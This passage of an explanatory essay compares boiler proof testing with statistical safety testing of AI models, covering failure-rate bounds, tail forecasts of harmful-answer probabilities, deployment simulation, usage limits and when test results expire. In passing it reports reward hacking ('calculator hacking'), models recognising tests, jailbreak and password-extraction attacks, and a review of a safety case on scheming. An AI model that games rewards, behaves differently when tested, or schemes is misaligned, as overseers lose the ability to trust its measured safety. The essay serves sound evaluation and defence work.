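For large n the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can state with 95% confidence that p is no higher than 3/n, or with 99% confidence that it is no higher than 4.6/n. After 10,000 clean trials the 95% bound is 0.0003, so there could still be about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the clean run alone cannot show that.

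*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the same mathematics to industrial safety software. To claim with 95% confidence that a program fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs 30,000 uses without a failure, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that many developers simply plug in the hours their software has run, although the formula is valid only under strict conditions. Past inputs must follow the same distribution as future inputs, each outcome must be independent of earlier ones, the failure probability must stay constant, and somebody must have noticed every failure.

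One of their examples is a program that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The operating record contains no such combination, so the record looks perfect. If the combination occasionally occurs at a new site, the program will fail there each time, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

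Testers of AI systems can adjust the bound when some of these conditions aren't met. If a grader catches only half the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. Dependence between trials can raise it much more. Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 100 answers to each of 100 queries, and that some queries almost always produce harm while the rest never do. The test then amounts to 100 independent trials, and the bound on the share of bad queries is 3%, a hundred times the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

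### Tested volume and service volume

A boiler inspector who tests at 1.5 times the service load uses a proof factor of 1.5, while an AI tester who runs 10,000 trials before a million uses has a proof factor of 0.01. In practice, the gap between testing and use can be much wider. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* compares evaluations on thousands of examples with a deployed model that might process billions of queries a day.

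Even a proof factor of 1.5 would give far less assurance for an AI system than for a boiler. After 1.5 million clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2 per million. At that rate, the chance of getting through the next million uses without a failure would be only about 14%. To be 95% confident that this chance is at least 95%, the tester would need about 58 million clean trials, a proof factor of 58. A factor of 1.5 is enough for a boiler because the test pressure's dominance over the operating pressure is not just a matter of probability.

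How much this matters depends on the failure. A developer may accept 300 rude answers in a million, but not 300 sets of instructions for a weapon.

The bound also requires test queries that resemble those the system receives in service. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

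Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts. The models also judged the simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did real ones, which removes much of the distortion from evaluation awareness.

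The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, a way of gaming the reward in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

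The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. The 3/n rule gives the same upper bound after 100,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, a billion answers could still include 30,000 failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that deployment simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough.

### Forecasting the worst query

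An inspector learns more by measuring the cracks in a boiler than by noting that it has not burst. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to queries. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, but the query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a harmful answer, can reveal a risk even when every sampled answer so far has been harmless.

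The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set, and then converts each one to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones, and a higher p always gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

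log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line to rarer queries. In a service with n queries, the worst query should have a score near the ψ at which S(ψ) = 1/n. The tester converts that score back to a probability to get the forecast.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. These two points define a line, but a real forecast would use ten.

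| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ = 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 0.017 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by about 0.41, which is equivalent to multiplying the exponent by two thirds. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, then continues to −2.67 and −1.78. Ten to the power of −1.78 is about 0.017.

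The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the worst query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.017 to about 0.003.

A developer may care more about the chance of any harmful answer than about the worst query. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk, and they found that it can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the invented case, adding up the probabilities along the line gives an expected total of about 0.1 harmful answers in 100,000 queries, or roughly a 10% chance of at least one.

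By comparison, 1,000 clean trials and the 3/n rule would allow up to 300 harmful answers in the same 100,000 queries. The forecast is about 3,000 times lower because it uses measured probabilities and assumes that the line stays straight, and most of the assurance is lost if that assumption is wrong.

Such small probabilities are also difficult to measure, because estimating a probability of one in a million by sampling requires millions of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence for each subject and calculating its probability from the model's probabilities for each token. This method is fast, but it misses every other wording of the same information.

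Angell, Singhal and colleagues offer another solution, importance sampling, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, and sample from that version. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers usually cannot apply it to a commercial model.

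Their results also show how much testing a single answer per request can understate the risk. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without any jailbreak. When the model gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

### How well the forecasts have held up

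Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They then made forecasts from a small part of these queries and checked them against a much larger part. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried.

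The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors averaged less than 0.02 in absolute terms.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a system seem safer than it is.

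All of these tests drew the service queries from the same source as the test queries, and none accounted for attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model and that users may find new applications for it. They also could not check a forecast against billions of queries, because generating that many would cost too much.

In a later test, described in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real users' prompts that were labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times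 too low for another 2,050.

Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the errors come from. The method assigns the highest test score a fixed degree of rarity, but on average that score is rarer than the method assumes. The fitted line therefore tends to forecast slightly too high, which is the safe direction. Forecasts can instead be too low if the true tail curves upward or if service includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks.

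Their password experiment shows how easily a test set can miss a kind of attack. They told a model never to reveal a password and sent it prompts designed to extract the password, 0.32% of which were specially optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, and a service set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. So in roughly four cases out of five, the service set would include a kind of attack that the test set had missed.

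No forecaster can fix this if the common queries reveal little about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained the model so that its worst scores followed the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 14 and 60. The training needs a restriction because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without the restriction, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

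Angell and colleagues had better results with a milder test. They had another language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the risk in the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. But because the split was random, almost every request had rewordings in both groups, so the predictions were never tested on a new kind of request.

Rewording one request, with no attempt to get past the safeguards, raised the elicitation probability of the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Tail forecasts are therefore reasonable evidence about a larger number of similar queries, but much weaker evidence about queries that attackers will write after studying the system.

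### What limits the load in service

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop the service after a fixed number of answers, which is the equivalent of a safety valve. In the invented case above, the forecast for the worst query reaches 1% at about 51,000 queries. A developer unwilling to accept a higher risk from any single query could pause the service there and test again. Jones and colleagues suggest a continuous version, in which the developer monitors the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecasts how much longer the service can run at low risk.

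Few developers would want to shut down a popular service after a fixed number of queries, so they have reason to limit individual users instead. Such a rate limit slows the growth in total attempts but doesn't cap the total. Suppose a query has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and each account is allowed 50 attempts a day. One account has about a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer that day. Twenty accounts together have about a 63% chance, and so does one account that keeps trying for 20 days.

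Closing accounts can limit how many attempts an attacker gets from each one. If monitoring recognises each hostile attempt with a probability of 20% and closes the account at once, the attacker gets about five attempts on average. The chance of success before closure is about 0.5%. To reach a 63% chance, the attacker now needs about 200 accounts instead of 20. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how hard it is to open an account. If anyone can open one in a minute with a new email address, opening 200 takes an afternoon.

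Access rules can limit the number of accounts. Suppose only 40 approved laboratories may use a system, and each may send a given type of query 50 times in total. Together they can send at most 2,000 such queries through approved accounts. A tester who sent 3,000 would have a proof factor of 1.5 in the number of attempts. As with any count of attempts, passing would still not guarantee that the system has no failures in service.

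| Limit | What it bounds | How the load can still exceed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Total quota | Answers to all users together | New kinds of query within the quota |
| Rate limit | Answers per account in a given time | More accounts or more time |
| Account closure | Recognised hostile attempts per account | New accounts, or attempts that monitoring misses |
| Access rules | Who can use the system | Shared or stolen logins, or a dishonest approved user |

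All four limits apply to the number of queries or users, and none of them limits an attacker's skill. An attacker can spend months developing a jailbreak on a model on a private computer and then use it on the commercial system in a single attempt, so even a quota of one query per person would not stop the attack. Developers of open-weight models cannot apply any limits after release, so they have to test at the heaviest load they think any user could produce.

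### When a result expires

Engineers base a pressure vessel's retest interval on how fast its cracks grow, then shorten it to leave a safety margin. For fracture-critical aerospace parts, Chell and colleagues report that the calculated remaining life may have to be as much as four times the interval to the next test. With a factor of four, the steel vessel with a guaranteed life of 542 days would need retesting about every 135 days.

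An AI model's test results can suddenly become outdated. A review of a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to decide when this has happened. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Its reasons were that such harm would require both great skill at stealth and an awareness of the model's own situation, and that the model had fallen short in tests.

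*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the findings of six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, but found no adequate account of how long the conclusion would remain valid. Under the model's published documentation, a result below the alert threshold also covers models developed before the next regular round of testing. The reviewers objected that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to increase the abilities whose absence the safety case depends on. They recommended that the case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

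How quickly an AI company's margin deteriorates depends partly on how successful its own researchers are. A boiler owner doesn't face this conflict, because nobody is trying to make the boiler's cracks grow.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or the model together with its memory, tools and safeguards. The case applied to "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Without these details, nobody can decide whether a new tool or a new group of users has taken the system outside the tested conditions.

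The reviewers also did not know whether the case excluded harm from honest mistakes, or from a scheming model combined with human misuse. Mistakes can cause severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

A test result should therefore list the events that would invalidate it, and the retest needed depends on the event. A retrained model needs a full retest. A model given a new tool needs tests of every task that could involve that tool. When someone publishes a new attack, the tester can try it and its variations within hours, and keep the rest of the result if none of them works.

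Gradual changes in how people use a system are harder to notice. An old test result can become badly wrong even if the average query has hardly changed. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the service is large enough. When they drew the test prompts in their password experiment only from the mildest group and the service prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from about 3 to about 14.

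A result also needs an expiry date, because the developer may not hear about every new attack. Suppose the developer estimates from past experience that each month there is a 10% chance somebody finds an attack that defeats the safeguards. The chance that the result is still valid is then 90% after one month, 73% after three and 53% after six. A developer who wants at least a 90% chance would have to retest monthly. Engineers do a similar calculation for crack growth, but they can measure how fast cracks grow in a laboratory, while the 10% is a guess about what people will invent.

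### Two specimen statements

A margin statement should let a reader see what the tester did, which object the result covers, when it expires and what it leaves out. The details in both examples below are invented. The boiler's statement could read:

> Boiler 7 held 150 psi on December 1, 2026, full of water at 75°F. Its working pressure is 100 psi, so the proof factor is 1.5. Its safety valves open at or below 100 psi. Our engineer calculates that any crack that survived the test would take at least four years to break the boiler if it is fired no more than 300 times a year. This statement applies to the boiler as it stood on the day of the test. It expires on December 1, 2027, or earlier if anyone repairs or alters the boiler, resets a safety valve, or fires the boiler more than 300 times. It does not cover low water, overheated plates, stress from uneven heating, or general thinning by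 corrosion.

The AI system in the other example is an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It needs separate results for ordinary use and for deliberate attack, because the loads have different units:

> Between November 2 and November 13, 2026, we sampled one answer to each of 375,000 queries drawn at random from October's conversations. Our grader, which caught 80% of planted failures in a check, found no advice to take a dangerous dose. We are 95% confident that the failure rate in such conversations is at most 1 in 100,000. We will give at most 1 million answers under this statement, which makes the test volume 0.375 times the service volume, and up to about 10 of those answers may contain such advice. Six experts who knew how the safeguards work also spent 20 hours each trying to obtain such advice, and all of them failed. We expect attackers to spend up to 5 hours, but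 we cannot enforce that limit. This statement applies to Assistant 4.2 with the instructions, filters, temperature and tools in our saved configuration. It expires after 1 million answers or on February 1, 2027, whichever comes first, or immediately if we change the configuration, admit a new group of users, or learn of an attack that works. It does not cover other kinds of harm, languages that were absent from October's conversations, attacks that appear after November 13, or failures that the model avoided only because it recognised the test.

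The bound for ordinary use allows for dangerous answers that the grader misses. If the grader catches 80% of them, the 375,000 answers count as 300,000, and the bound is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. A hospital that could accept at most one dangerous answer in a million would need a test ten times as large, 3.75 million answers, with no dangerous answers found. More hours of expert attack would not reduce the number of answers needed, because they don't test ordinary use.

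The developer can also check the statement against real use, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. At the stated limit of 1 in 100,000, the first 300,000 answers in service should contain no more than three failures on average. If reviewers confirm eight, the developer should withdraw the statement immediately, without waiting for the date or the millionth answer, because the chance of eight or more failures at that rate is about 1%.
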